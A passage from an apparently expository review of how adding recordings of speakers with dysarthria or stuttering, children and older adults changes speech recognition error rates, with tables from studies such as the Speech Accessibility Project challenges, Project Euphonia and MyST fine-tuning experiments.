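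Text could supply some of what is missing for recognizers that accept a separate language model. Mojarad and Tang (2025) gave wav2vec 2.0 a simple language model built from CORAAL transcripts. Errors on words prone to the two kinds of shortening fell 35%, from 12,734 to 8,283, without any new audio. Mistakes in which the system wrote a similar-sounding word, as it might write "guess" for "tes'", fell from 1,006 to 277. But the transcripts included those of the interviews used in the test, so the language model was built from text that contained the correct answers. The experiment needs repeating with transcripts from other speakers, which would cost little compared with recording hundreds more hours of speech.

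## Adding speakers with disabilities

People who share an accent tend to change the same sounds in the same way, so recordings of some of them help a recognizer with the rest. But a disability can alter speech differently from one person to the next, even when the diagnosis is the same. Tobin and Tomanek (2021) point out in *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition Trained on Small Disordered Speech Datasets* that many people with impaired speech also have trouble moving. These people could therefore gain more than most users from controlling devices by voice.

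### How dysarthria and stuttering alter speech

Dysarthria comes from speech muscles that are weak or hard to control. Consonants become imprecise, vowels shift, air escapes through the nose, and speech may be very slow, very fast or uneven. The pattern depends partly on the cause. People with Parkinson's disease often speak quietly and at a flat pitch, in a breathy voice or even a whisper. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which destroys the nerve cells that control muscles, often makes speech worse over time, whereas speech with cerebral palsy is fairly stable. If someone's "pat", "bat" and "mat" sound nearly alike, a recognizer has to rely on context to tell them apart.

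Stuttering mainly disrupts the flow of speech. A speaker may repeat a sound or word, prolong a sound, or block, unable to start the next sound for several seconds. The words are often as clear as anyone's, but training data from fluent speakers contains few such repetitions and blocks.

In *EasyCall corpus*, Turrisi, Braccia and colleagues (2021) tested Microsoft's and IBM's recognizers on short phone commands in Italian. The more accurate system had a WER of 6.55% for 11 speakers without dysarthria and 61.90% for 12 speakers with it, an absolute gap of 55 points and a relative gap of 845%. They scored the output against the command each person was trying to say, so if someone pronounced "stop" as "top" and the system wrote "top", that counted as an error. This scoring suits a product that has to carry out the command, but it also counts speakers' mispronunciations against the system.

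### Why the older corpora were too small

Recording tires many people with dysarthria, which kept early corpora small. *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) identifies UA-Speech, with 22 hours from 16 speakers, as the largest public English corpus suitable for repeatable training and testing between 2008 and 2023. Its speakers have cerebral palsy and read single words, such as digits, computer commands and the radio alphabet. TORGO, another widely used corpus, has eight speakers with dysarthria. Nemours has 11, who read nonsense sentences such as "The shin is going the who".

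A general model has to work for people whose voices were not in its training data. A developer who kept four UA-Speech speakers for testing would have 12 left for training, too few to cover the combinations of diagnosis, severity, age and gender among future users. With so few speakers and a short word list, a network can lower its training loss by learning those speakers' individual habits and the particular words on the list. *Robust Cross-Etiology and Speaker-Independent Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2025) reports that the small number of speakers and the isolated words in UA-Speech and TORGO made it hard to build a system that works for new speakers.

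Meanwhile, speech recognition improved faster for people without dysarthria. Zheng and colleagues cite an estimate that between 2008 and 2023, the lowest error rates fell by a factor of five for people without dysarthria and by a factor of three for people with it. The ratio between the two groups' error rates therefore grew by about two thirds.

### The 2025 challenge

The Speech Accessibility Project at the University of Illinois set out to end this shortage with money from Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft. It began with people who had Parkinson's disease, ALS, cerebral palsy or Down syndrome, or who had had a stroke. Recruiting them was difficult because some distrusted the project or linked research with bad experiences. By August 2025, the project had enrolled nearly 2,000 of the 4,500 people its partner organizations had referred (Speech Accessibility Project, 2025).

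For a public challenge in 2025, the project released about 415 hours of speech from 524 people. The organizers assigned 369 people to training, 55 to development and 50 to each of two test sets, with no speaker in more than one part. They also left out test recordings whose sentences appeared in the training data. The final ranking used 8,043 recordings (about 23 hours) kept on a private server.

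The scoring was more lenient than the standard WER formula. The organizers capped each recording's WER at 100%. They also compared each output with two transcripts, one with hesitations and self-corrections and one without, and counted the lower WER.

As a baseline, the organizers ran eight public models without fine-tuning. The best, Whisper large-v2, had a WER of 17.82% on the final test. The winning team, from Toyohashi University of Technology in Japan (Speech Accessibility Project, 2025), reached 8.11%, which is 54% lower. Only 12 of the 22 teams beat the baseline, so access to the recordings did not guarantee a better recognizer.

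Everyone in the test had a disability, so the result measures improvement for these speakers but not the gap between them and speakers without disabilities. It also doesn't show whether the winning system became worse at transcribing other speech, as most of Coats's fine-tuned models did.

### How much the recordings contributed

The winning system's 9.7-point improvement over Whisper combines the effect of the new recordings with that of several other changes. In *Fine-tuning Parakeet-TDT for Dysarthric Speech Recognition in the Speech Accessibility Project Challenge*, Takahashi, Hojo and colleagues (2025) started from a different model, Nvidia's Parakeet, because they expected the best results from a recognizer that was already very accurate. They used software that matches each word of a transcript to its place in the audio to cut long recordings into sentences. They also trained on artificially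 altered copies of the recordings and averaged the parameters of several saved versions of the model.

A fairer estimate compares one model before and after fine-tuning. Three later projects made this comparison using the same corpus or its larger successor, with test speakers absent from training: dys-asr's *parakeet-ctc-0.6b-sapc2*, a model published on Hugging Face; *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (Moure, Pokel and colleagues, 2026); and *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech* (Nguyen, Dinh and Phan, 2026). Nguyen and colleagues measured character error rate (CER), the share of wrong letters, which is usually lower than the WER.

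| Model and test | Speakers | Measure | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dys-asr: small Parakeet | 124 | WER | 24.62% | 11.51% | 53% |
| Moure and colleagues: Voxtral | 437 | WER | 13.9% | 6.7% | 52% |
| Nguyen and colleagues: large Parakeet, sentences also in training | 124 | CER | 16.18% | 2.58% | 84% |
| Nguyen and colleagues: large Parakeet, new sentences | 124 | CER | 9.89% | 6.42% | 35% |

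Fine-tuning alone roughly halved the errors in the first two rows, so the recordings clearly help. But the project gives many speakers the same prompts, and the last two rows show how much a familiar sentence improves recognition. About 78% of the recordings in Nguyen and colleagues' analysis used sentences that were also in their training data. Dys-asr tested on the same 47,929 recordings, so its 53% reduction probably overstates the benefit for someone dictating an email. The 2025 challenge excluded shared sentences, which makes its result more impressive. If adding recordings removes only about a third of the errors on new sentences, the winner's other methods may also have contributed substantially.

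The choice of Parakeet probably mattered less than the fine-tuning and model averaging. On a panel of 41 speakers, Nguyen and colleagues found a character error rate (CER) of 12.16% for the original Parakeet and 12.73% for Whisper large-v3. Fine-tuning Parakeet and averaging several versions of it lowered the CER to 6.09%.

Dys-asr's first attempt at such training made recognition worse, with a WER of 32.08% on a hidden test, compared with 17.45% for the original model. The transcripts in the second release contain the interview question in square brackets, although the speaker only saw it on the screen. The developers left these questions in, affecting 31% of the training audio, and so taught the model to write sentences that nobody had said. For the second attempt, they removed the questions but also dropped recordings longer than 30 seconds, so the correction may not explain all of the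 improvement over the first attempt.

### Parkinson's disease and ALS

The average WER in the 2025 challenge mostly reflects speakers with Parkinson's disease. They supplied 73.4% of the training speech and 75.9% of the test speech, because the project made most of its recordings while it was recruiting only people with that diagnosis. Yet people with ALS gained the most from training.

| Diagnosis | Untuned Whisper, WER | Top five systems, average WER | Reduction |
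|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's disease | 17.09% | 10.06% | 41% |
| ALS | 16.88% | 7.36% | 56% |

The results also varied far more between individuals with Parkinson's disease than between those with ALS. When Zheng and colleagues calculated a WER for each speaker, the winning system averaged 9.61% for Parkinson's disease, with a standard deviation of 14 points, and 5.05% for ALS, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points. Because a WER can't be negative, a standard deviation larger than the average means that a few people with very high error rates pull the average up. The best system's 8% error rate is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work for any one person with Parkinson's disease.

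Zheng and colleagues suggest that ALS speakers may have gained more because those in the test happened to be more alike. Their test included only 50 people in all, and they reported no results for Down syndrome, cerebral palsy or stroke because too few speakers had those diagnoses. The comparison is weak evidence about ALS, but it is still a reason not to assume that a group's gain will match its share of the recordings.

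### The second challenge

The Speech Accessibility Project's *SAPC2 website* describes a second challenge, held in 2026, with a larger corpus, a better balance of diagnoses and a separate track for live transcription. Of the 875 training speakers, 311 have Parkinson's disease, 167 have ALS, 167 have cerebral palsy, 145 have Down syndrome and 85 have had a stroke. Parkinson's disease is much less common in the hidden tests, where 13 of the 193 speakers have it.

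On the first hidden test, Nguyen and colleagues' best entry had a word error rate of 11.69%, compared with 21.53% for the organizers' baseline. The winning entry in 2025 had a lower rate, 8.11%, but it was tested on different speakers, and the baseline that year was also lower. The team's live versions, which ran on ordinary processors without a graphics card, were almost as accurate as the offline ones.

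The more balanced corpus makes it possible to compare all five diagnoses, though the groups are still small. The 41 people in the middle columns are also among the 124 in the last column, so the two sets of results are not independent.

| Diagnosis | CER before fine-tuning (Nguyen and colleagues) | CER after | Speakers | WER after fine-tuning, average per speaker (dys-asr) | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
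| Parkinson's disease | 7.51% | 4.76% | 11 | 7.49% | 35 |
| ALS | 8.60% | 4.95% | 10 | 9.42% | 29 |
| Cerebral palsy | 20.37% | 8.49% | 9 | 20.38% | 28 |
| Down syndrome | 14.73% | 7.00% | 7 | 21.64% | 20 |
| Stroke | 20.59% | 8.56% | 4 | 14.80% | 12 |

In Nguyen and colleagues' study, fine-tuning narrowed the gap in error rates between speakers with cerebral palsy and speakers with Parkinson's disease from 12.9 to 3.7 percentage points, or from 171% to 78% in relative terms. The groups had only nine and 11 speakers, so chance could account for much of the change. The interval for the cerebral palsy error rate before fine-tuning runs from 10% to 40%. In Dys-asr, which has larger groups, error rates are still nearly three times as high for speakers with cerebral palsy and Down syndrome as for those with Parkinson's disease.

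Diagnosis is also a poor guide to how an individual will fare. Dys-asr's model had a WER of 1.2% for the best recognized of the 124 speakers and 71.5% for the worst. Nguyen and colleagues therefore grouped the same people by how badly Whisper transcribed them, then compared Parakeet before and after fine-tuning. Using one recognizer to form the groups and another to measure the change avoids choosing people for an unlucky result and then counting their return to normal as progress. These are the results on new sentences:

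| Whisper's CER for the speaker | Speakers | Parakeet's CER before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 37 | 2.38% | 1.91% | 20% |
| 5–15% | 38 | 5.57% | 4.04% | 27% |
| 15–30% | 23 | 17.00% | 10.89% | 36% |
| 30% or more | 26 | 51.88% | 30.62% | 41% |

Recognition improved most, in both absolute and relative terms, for the people with the highest error rates, so the gap within the group narrowed. Almost a third of the letters in their transcripts were still wrong. Nguyen and colleagues also tried several changes that made no difference to the average but worsened results for slow or severely affected speakers.

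### One model for everyone or one for each speaker

Developers can train a recognizer on speech from other people with disabilities or from the person who will use it. Google's Project Euphonia, which collected more than a million recordings from over 1,000 people with impaired speech, has tested both approaches.

In 2021, Tobin and Tomanek fine-tuned a separate model for each of 195 people. They set a target WER of 15% for home commands such as "Turn on the radio", because Google Assistant carried out about 80% of commands correctly at that level. The table gives the share of people whose model reached the target.

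| Severity | People | No recordings | 50 phrases (about 4 minutes) | 250 phrases (about 18 minutes) | All phrases (typically 2 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 69 | 45% | 93% | 96% | 99% |
| Moderate | 62 | 10% | 60% | 81% | 94% |
| Severe | 49 | 10% | 27% | 47% | 69% |

A few minutes of speech were enough for most people with mild impairments. People with severe impairments needed far more, and they often find recording hardest. Two hours of audio takes much longer than two hours to record. Earlier participants spent four to seven hours on 1,500 phrases. The study excluded people who could not record at least 1,000 phrases. Conversation was also harder to recognize than commands. Even with all their recordings, only 52% of people with severe impairments reached an easier target of 20%.

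Recognition of spontaneous speech improved too, even though the models had trained only on prompted phrases. For 15 people who talked about a topic of their choice, training on 50 phrases lowered the WER by an average of 34%, and training on 250 lowered it by 45%.

A general model requires no extra work from the user. In *Towards a Single ASR Model That Generalizes to Disordered Speech*, Tobin, Tomanek and Venugopalan (2024) added 1,158 hours from 1,246 Euphonia speakers to about 100,000 hours of other transcribed speech. They tested the model on 199 other people saying phrases that were not in the added recordings. In the best of five training mixtures, the word error rate fell from 10.7% to 7.3% for mild impairments, from 29.5% to 19.6% for moderate ones and from 48.1% to 31.3% for severe ones. On spontaneous conversation by 29 people, it fell by 26%.

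Unlike the Speech Accessibility Project's challenges, this experiment also included typical speech. The WER stayed at 13.5% on a US English test and did not rise on LibriSpeech audiobooks. Since errors fell by about a third for people with impaired speech and stayed the same for others, both the absolute and the relative gap between them narrowed. This is some of the clearest evidence that diversification can help one group without harming another. However, errors fell by nearly the same proportion in all three severity groups, so the relative gap between severe and mild impairments only narrowed from 350% to 329%. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment because the participants' consent does not allow Google to publish the recordings.

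Tobin and colleagues report that the general model closed 64% of the distance to personalized models. They compared a new general model of two billion parameters with personalized versions of an older one that had 140 million, so the figure partly reflects the larger model:

| Model | Before, WER | One model for everyone | One model per speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older, small | 38.2% | 26.4% | 11.3% |
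| Newer, large | 28.8% | 17.5% | not tested |

For the older model, the general version closed only 44% of the gap. A personalized version of the newer model would probably have had a word error rate (WER) below 11.3%, which would also make the 64% figure too high.

Tobin and colleagues think a general model may be good enough for many people with mild impairments, while people with severe impairments, or who need high accuracy at work, may still need a personal one. A personal model has to be updated if the speaker's voice changes as a disease progresses. Some people cannot record even a few minutes of speech because their condition affects their reading, movement, attention or stamina.

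Newer methods require less effort or better protect privacy. Moure and colleagues cite a 2025 system based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash that reached a WER of about 5% on the first challenge's tests after receiving a few examples of the same person's speech, without training a separate model. *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* (2026) describes training and running a personal model on the user's own hardware, so that the recordings never leave it. Recording the phrases one uses most may be a good start. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, the CER was only 0.75% when a person repeated a sentence from their own training recordings. However, the recordings came from the same sessions, and the model may be less accurate on another day.

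### Commercial and multimodal systems

Many people will never use a specially trained recognizer, so the accuracy of ordinary products matters more to them. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2026) tested eight commercial services on TORGO in September 2025. Four were conventional recognizers and four were language models that accept audio, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

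| Severity | Speakers | Lowest WER | Highest WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 2 | 0.9% (GPT-4o) | 7.6% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Moderate | 2 | 17.7% (Whisper) | 31.6% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Severe | 4 | 51.8% (AssemblyAI) | 68.8% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |

The language models had no advantage on severe dysarthria, although their ability to predict likely words might have helped with unclear sounds. GPT-4o sometimes responded in another language. Instructing it to transcribe the English speech word for word lowered its WER for speakers with severe dysarthria from 60.1% to 52.9%, but similar instructions did not consistently help Gemini. The exact figures mean little with only eight speakers, and even two whom TORGO classifies as severe had very different average WERs, 49.3% and 77.5%. TORGO has also been public for more than a decade, so some of these services may have been trained on it. Newer models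 may do better.

Moure and colleagues ran a larger test in 2026, with 25 systems and 11,218 recordings from the Speech Accessibility Project. Without fine-tuning, the most accurate system was Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR, with a WER of 13.4%, compared with 14.4% for Whisper large-v3, released in 2023. General progress had therefore helped these speakers very little, whereas fine-tuning Mistral's Voxtral on recordings like theirs halved its errors.

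They also tried using descriptions in place of recordings, giving ten audio-language models the speaker's diagnosis or a clinician's ratings of features such as imprecise consonants and breathiness. Four models barely changed and five became worse, one by 20 points. The tenth seemed to improve, but only because it had been describing the audio until it was prompted to transcribe it. In the two models the researchers checked further, another person's clinical profile was not consistently better or worse than the speaker's own. Fine-tuning Voxtral on audio and profiles gave a WER of 6.6%, compared with 6.7% on audio alone. A label such as "cerebral palsy, imprecise consonants" evidently does not specify how a particular speaker pronounces a word.

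Companies have access to the Speech Accessibility Project's recordings. The project says that Microsoft announced accuracy gains of 18% to 60% using them, but without the starting error rates, readers cannot tell how usable the product became.

### People who stutter

Stuttered speech has had much less attention in these experiments, although Lin and colleagues list voice assistants that fail people who stutter as a form of exclusion from services. The training data for Euphonia's general model included 50 people who stutter and the test data included 13, but Tobin and colleagues gave no separate error rate for them. The first Speech Accessibility Project corpus had seven speakers with extremely long runs of stuttering, who took part because of another diagnosis.

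To measure improvement for this group, researchers must first decide what counts as a correct transcript. Suppose someone says "I I I want to go home" and the recognizer writes exactly that. The WER is zero if the reference transcript includes the repetitions, but 40% if the reference is the intended five-word sentence, because the output has two extra words. A speech therapist may need the repetitions, while someone dictating a message almost certainly wants them removed. The challenge accepts either version, so it doesn't penalize a system for producing one rather than the other, but a low score then doesn't guarantee that users will get the kind of transcript they need.

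In May 2026, the Speech Accessibility Project (2026) began recruiting adults who stutter, with help from the nonprofit AImpower.org, and adults who are deaf or hard of hearing, with help from Gallaudet University. It cannot enroll people in Illinois, Texas or Washington because of state privacy laws. Training on recordings of people who stutter could teach a recognizer to handle repeated and prolonged sounds, but it would not by itself stop a voice assistant from interrupting during a silent block.

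## Adding children and older adults

A child's vocal tract is shorter than an adult's, so it resonates at higher frequencies. Children's pitch is also higher and ranges more widely, and they are still learning to pronounce words. *Continuous Learning for Children's ASR* (Ahadzi, Singh and colleagues, 2025) points out that one child's speech can change within a fairly short time. Sudden changes of topic in children's speech also make the next word harder to predict. *Kid-Whisper* (Attia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) quotes a child who goes from talking about lying in bed to football to an electric train set in a single recording.

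In old age, people lose some control over their vocal organs. According to Patel and colleagues, this makes their articulation less distinct and their speech slower, with more pauses. *Decoding while Adapting* (2026), a study of elderly speech, adds that declining language abilities can affect word choice and sentence structure.

### Dutch speakers from 7 to over 65

Feng, Kudina and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, trained a recognizer on 483 hours of Dutch speech from adults aged 18 to 65. They tested it on JASMIN-CGN, a corpus in which children, teenagers and older adults read aloud and talk to a machine. These are the WERs for native speakers in the Netherlands:

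| Group | Reading aloud | Talking to a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Teenagers (12–16) | 18.4% | 35.3% |
| Older adults (65 and over) | 24.2% | 39.5% |
| Children (7–11) | 35.3% | 43.4% |

The gap in error rate between children and teenagers was 16.9 percentage points on read speech but only 8.1 when they talked to a machine, because the change of style raised the teenagers' error rate more. JASMIN-CGN has no native speakers between 17 and 64, so it can't be used to compare each group's error rate with that of adults like those in the training data.

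Training on more adult speech does not reliably improve recognition of children's speech. Patel and colleagues also fine-tuned a small version of Whisper on their recordings of Dutch adults. On read speech, the WER fell from 17.1% to 7.8% for adults similar to those recorded and from 34.1% to 28.2% for older adults, but rose from 40.3% to 40.9% for children. When the children talked to a machine, however, their WER fell from 54.5% to 43.5%.

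Training on speech from the missing age groups appears far more effective. In *Improving the Inclusivity of Dutch Speech Recognition by Fine-tuning Whisper*, Shekoufandeh, Boersma and van den Bosch (2025) fine-tuned a larger Whisper model on JASMIN-CGN itself. Training on speech from native children, a group that seems to include the teenagers, lowered their WER from 26.1% to 5.5%, and training on older adults' speech lowered theirs from 28.7% to 9.1%.

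Some of this gain is unrelated to age. The version trained only on older adults also lowered the children's WER by 3 points, and the version trained only on children lowered the older adults' by 5.5 points. Both versions had presumably adapted to the corpus's short sentences and recording conditions. The researchers also don't say whether they kept the test speakers out of the training data.

### Fine-tuning on MyST

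Most experiments in English use My Science Tutor (MyST), in which 1,371 American pupils in grades 3 to 5, aged about 8 to 11, discuss science with a virtual tutor. About 197 hours of it have transcripts, but Attia and colleagues found that some transcripts belonged to a different recording and others looked like the output of a poor recognizer. They removed recordings on which Whisper's WER exceeded 50%, and then those with fewer than three words. This cleaning lowered the original Whisper's WER on the test set from 26.2% to 14.2% without any further training, mostly because it removed the short recordings.

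Researchers clean the MyST corpus and standardize its text in different ways, so results from different papers are not comparable. The same untuned small Whisper model has a WER of 14.1% in Attia and colleagues' study, 22.2% in *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR* (Goodarzi, Wabnik and colleagues, 2026), and 26.2% in *Adaptation of Whisper models to child speech recognition* (Jain, Barcovschi and colleagues, 2023).

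Goodarzi and colleagues tested whether training on speech from one group of children helps a system recognize speech from another. Their second corpus, ENNI, contains recordings of children aged 7 to 12 telling stories from pictures.

| Fine-tuning data | WER on MyST | WER on ENNI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 19.8% |
| MyST, 168 hours, 567 children | 14.6% | 17.7% |
| ENNI, 9.5 hours, 116 children | 21.7% | 8.8% |

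For recognizing children's storytelling, training on 9.5 hours of other children telling stories helped much more than training on 168 hours of science tutoring. The children in both datasets are of similar ages, so the difference must come largely from the task, the wording and the recordings. A developer building a recognizer for reading lessons can't assume that any large corpus of children's speech will work.

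Attia and colleagues' 2023 results show that fine-tuning on MyST can even make recognition worse. They trained the small English-only Whisper model on about 125 hours of the corpus and also tested it on CSLU Kids, a corpus of American children's speech, and on adults reading audiobooks.

| Test | WER before | WER after |
|---|---|---|
| MyST | 13.9% | 9.1% |
| CSLU Kids, spontaneous speech | 32.0% | 28.5% |
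| CSLU Kids, read speech | 21.3% | 33.9% |
| Adults (LibriSpeech) | 3.1% | 4.2% |

Many of the read prompts in CSLU Kids are single words, which give a decoder no context. The cleaning may have made this worse because it removed all one- and two-word recordings from the training data and joined the rest into clips of up to 30 seconds. The absolute gap between MyST and the adult audiobooks fell from 10.9 to 4.9 points, but about a fifth of that drop came from worse results for adults.

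Fine-tuning on children's speech doesn't have to reduce accuracy on adults. When Jain and colleagues fine-tuned the large Whisper model on 55 hours of children's speech from MyST, its word error rate (WER) on adult speech fell slightly, from 5.4% to 4.8%. The WER of a wav2vec 2.0 model trained on the same recordings rose from 3.3% to 6.4%. Improvement on other children was as uneven as in the later studies. The large Whisper model's WER fell from 73.7% to 10.9% on a British children's corpus but rose from 12.7% to 15.7% on an American one.

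General models have also improved. In *TICL* (2025), Microsoft's Phi-4 multimodal model had WERs of 12.8% on MyST and 14.4% on ENNI without fine-tuning on children's speech. Leading models still do worse on children than on adults, though. The Learning Agency's *Closing the Child Speech Recognition Gap* puts their WERs at about 5% for adults in everyday settings and 11 to 18% for children.

### Younger and older children

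MyST covers only a few years of childhood, and they are not the hardest ones. Singh, Sahidullah and Kinnunen (2025), in *Causal Analysis of ASR Errors for Children*, ran an untuned Whisper on the read speech in CSLU Kids and reported the WER by school grade:

| Kindergarten | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Grade 4 | Grade 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84.6% | 37.5% | 28.0% | 23.1% | 17.5% | 18.7% |

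Inserted words account for more than half of the kindergarten WER. In grade 6, the children start reading mostly single words and the WER jumps to 30.3%, although their speech does not suddenly become less clear. In the researchers' statistical model, the number of words in a recording and the child's age had the strongest effects on errors, ahead of pronunciation and background noise. When age groups are given different tasks, the effect of the task can therefore be mistaken for an effect of age.

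DrivenData's *On Top of Pasketti*, a public competition that ended in April 2026, provided data on younger children. The organizers gathered more than 515 hours of read, prompted and spontaneous speech. Flasterstein, Daley and Moshontz report in *Meet the winners of the On Top of Pasketti* that the winning entry had a WER of 19.4%, less than half that of either Whisper or Attia and colleagues' model. All three top entries were fine-tuned versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR, so the choice of model may explain part of the improvement.

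The winner's own tests with Nvidia's Parakeet give a better idea of what the recordings contributed. Fine-tuning lowered the model's overall WER from 32.0% to 23.5%. Schools would most like to use such a system in classrooms, but in noisy ones its WER fell only from 56.8% to 56.1%.

DrivenData later retrained the winning approach on more data and released the resulting model. Its WER is still 31% at ages 3 to 4, but falls to 11% at 5 to 7, 10% at 8 to 11 and 5% from 12 up. The similar rates for the two middle groups are encouraging, given how much worse Whisper did on first-graders than on fourth-graders in CSLU Kids. The 5% rate for the oldest group is weak evidence of how well the model handles ordinary conversation, because it comes from recordings of individual speech sounds.

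### Why children's recordings are scarce

Even the competition's 515 hours are much less than general models like Whisper train on. In the United States, an online service needs a parent's consent before collecting a recording from a child under 13. Ahadzi and colleagues write that European and US privacy rules also require organizations to delete children's data once it has served its immediate purpose, so a company may be unable to keep old recordings for later training.

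They simulated a developer in this position by dividing MyST into ten batches and fine-tuning a small Whisper on each in turn. Such training can overwrite what the model learned earlier, and the WER rose from 21.4% after the first batch to 22.3% after the tenth. The researchers then added a penalty to the loss:

loss = loss on new recordings + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is one of the network's internal numbers, θᵢ* is its value after the previous batch, and Fᵢ estimates how much earlier performance depended on it. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty, which discourages changes to the numbers that mattered most. With the penalty, the WER after ten batches was 21.1%. The penalty prevented the loss, but more than 100 additional hours of speech brought almost no gain. Ahadzi and colleagues attribute this to the narrow age range of MyST, which makes every batch much like the last.

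Recording and transcribing children's speech is also hard. Young children tire quickly, and those who can't read need pictures or questions instead of written prompts. Transcribers must decide whether to write "eye doh-noh" as "I don't know", as in the competition's word track, or as the child pronounced it.

Sharing is also restricted. TalkBank's *Child Speech Challenge*, the page for one of the competition's corpora, requires each user to apply for access. DrivenData partly worked around this by training its final models on sensitive recordings and releasing only the models.

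### Turning older voices into children's

Voice conversion software changes the voice in a recording but keeps the words, so it could in principle turn plentiful adult speech into children's speech. Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Improving child speech recognition with augmented child-like speech*, tried this with Dutch teenagers' speech because the JASMIN-CGN corpus has no ordinary adult speech to convert. They tested on six children aged 7 to 12.

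| Training data | Children's WER |
|---|---|
| 425 hours of adults | 47.2% |
| Adults and 5 hours of teenagers | 32.7% |
| The same, plus teenagers converted to children's voices | 30.8% |
| The same, plus teenagers with raised pitch instead | 26.0% |
| Adults, teenagers and 7 hours of real children | 12.3% |
| The same, plus children converted to other children's voices | 9.1% |

Adding teenagers' speech converted to sound like children's lowered the word error rate by about 2 points, while only raising the pitch of the teenagers' recordings lowered it by nearly 7. Seven hours of real children's speech lowered it by 20 points. Zhang and colleagues think the converted speech lacked children's typical pronunciations and wording, which conversion does not add. Conversion worked better when the original speaker was already a child.

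*Speech Recognition for Automatically Assessing Afrikaans and isiXhosa Preschool Oral Narratives* (2025) reports a similar result with speech from real adults. Converting a general corpus of adult speech was no better than using it unchanged. Converting half an hour of adult speech that matched the children's task lowered the WER by about 2 points in each language (from 33.7% to 31.6% and from 70.2% to 68.1%). Increasing the unconverted adult speech from 5 to 30 minutes had already lowered the WER by 8 to 9 points.

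Goodarzi and colleagues generated new sentences in the cloned voices of 80 children from ENNI. Training on these sentences alone lowered the WER on real ENNI recordings from 19.8% to 16.4%, about 30% of the improvement gained by training on real speech. Adding the synthetic speech to the real recordings made no clear difference. Synthetic speech may therefore help a developer who has almost no recordings of children, but so far it is a poor replacement for real ones.

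### Older adults: age, dialect or illness

There is less evidence on older adults, and the best results from fine-tuning have not been reproduced with new speakers. *Out of the Box, into the Clinic?* (van Dijk, Kuiper and colleagues, 2025) tested a Whisper model that Shekoufandeh and colleagues had fine-tuned on the speech of older Dutch adults. The test used recordings of ten other people aged 65 or over talking to a health chatbot. The fine-tuned model had a WER of 14%, compared with 10% for the original model and 6% for a newer Whisper that had not been fine-tuned. The test contained only 11 minutes of speech, and the reference transcripts were based on corrected output from the newer model, which favours that model. But the fine-tuned model also did worse than the original on Common Voice recordings of people over 60 reading sentences, with a WER of 7% compared with 4%.

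On those read sentences, van Dijk and colleagues found no sign of an age gap. The newer Whisper had a WER of 4% for the over-60s, the same as other researchers had reported for the whole Dutch collection. People over 60 who volunteer to record themselves online may be healthier than most people their age.

Feng and colleagues' regional results suggest that much of the gap they found for older adults was due to dialect. These are the WERs for read speech:

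| Region | Teenagers | Older adults |
|---|---|---|
| West Netherlands | 19.3% | 20.8% |
| Transitional region | 22.9% | 23.7% |
| North Netherlands | 16.8% | 17.0% |
| South Netherlands | 17.9% | 35.7% |
| Flanders (Belgium) | 40.5% | 29.9% |

In three of the four Dutch regions, older adults did almost as well as teenagers. The overall gap came mainly from 16 older people in the south, and in Flanders the teenagers did worse than the older adults. Feng and colleagues infer that older people in the Netherlands have stronger regional accents than the young. If so, recording more southern speakers might help more than adding people over 65. Age may matter more in spontaneous speech, since when talking to a machine, older adults in the west and the transitional region had WERs 4 to 5 points above the teenagers'. Region does not explain the children's results, because their WER on read speech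 was at least 10 points above the teenagers' wherever the researchers tested both.

Illness is another possible cause. *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (2026) reports that Whisper is less accurate for older adults with dementia, and that quieter speech and unsteady loudness are associated with more errors. A sample of older people that includes some with undiagnosed dementia could therefore show an "age" gap that would not appear among healthy people of the same age.

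Treating everyone over 65 as one group also hides differences. In *WildElder* (2025), a study of elderly Chinese speakers, a fine-tuned recognizer's character error rate was fairly stable for speakers aged 70 to 85 but rose sharply above that age. The error rate was 16.9% for men and 10.4% for women. Few corpora have enough very old speakers to check such patterns. The English data in *Elderly-Contextual Data Augmentation via Speech Synthesis for Elderly ASR* (2026), which covers people aged 70 and over, totals less than 13 hours, and 77% of the speakers are men.

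## Choosing between more speakers, hours and accents

A developer with a fixed budget has to decide whether each additional hour of recording should come from someone who has already recorded several hours, a new speaker with the same accent, or a speaker whose accent is missing from the corpus. Existing corpora differ in speakers, hours and accents all at once, so comparing them does not show which choice helps most. An experiment has to vary one of these and hold the other two fixed.

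### More speakers or more hours

In *Effects of Speaker Count, Duration, and Accent Diversity on Zero-Shot Accent Robustness*, Yong, Pratap and colleagues (2025) ran such experiments in three languages. Each experiment started from MMS, a 300-million-parameter Meta model pretrained on speech in many languages. They fine-tuned it on a few hours of speech from people with one accent, then tested it on speech from people with unseen accents.

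| Language | Accent in training | Accents in the test | Test speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | American | Arabic, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin, Spanish, Vietnamese | 6 |
| Spanish | Mexican | Four regions of Spain | 647 |
| Mandarin | Anhui province | Seven other parts of China | 43 |

They scored the output by character error rate (CER), the share of wrong characters. A Chinese character usually stands for a whole syllable, so the Mandarin scores are not comparable with the others.

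The main experiment kept the total amount of speech fixed and divided it among more people:

| Language | Total speech | CER, 5 speakers | CER, 10 speakers | CER, 15 speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 300 minutes | 17.3% | 15.9% | 15.7% |
| Spanish | 300 minutes | 7.8% | 7.5% | 7.2% |
| Mandarin | 150 minutes | 60.3% | 51.6% | 39.9% |

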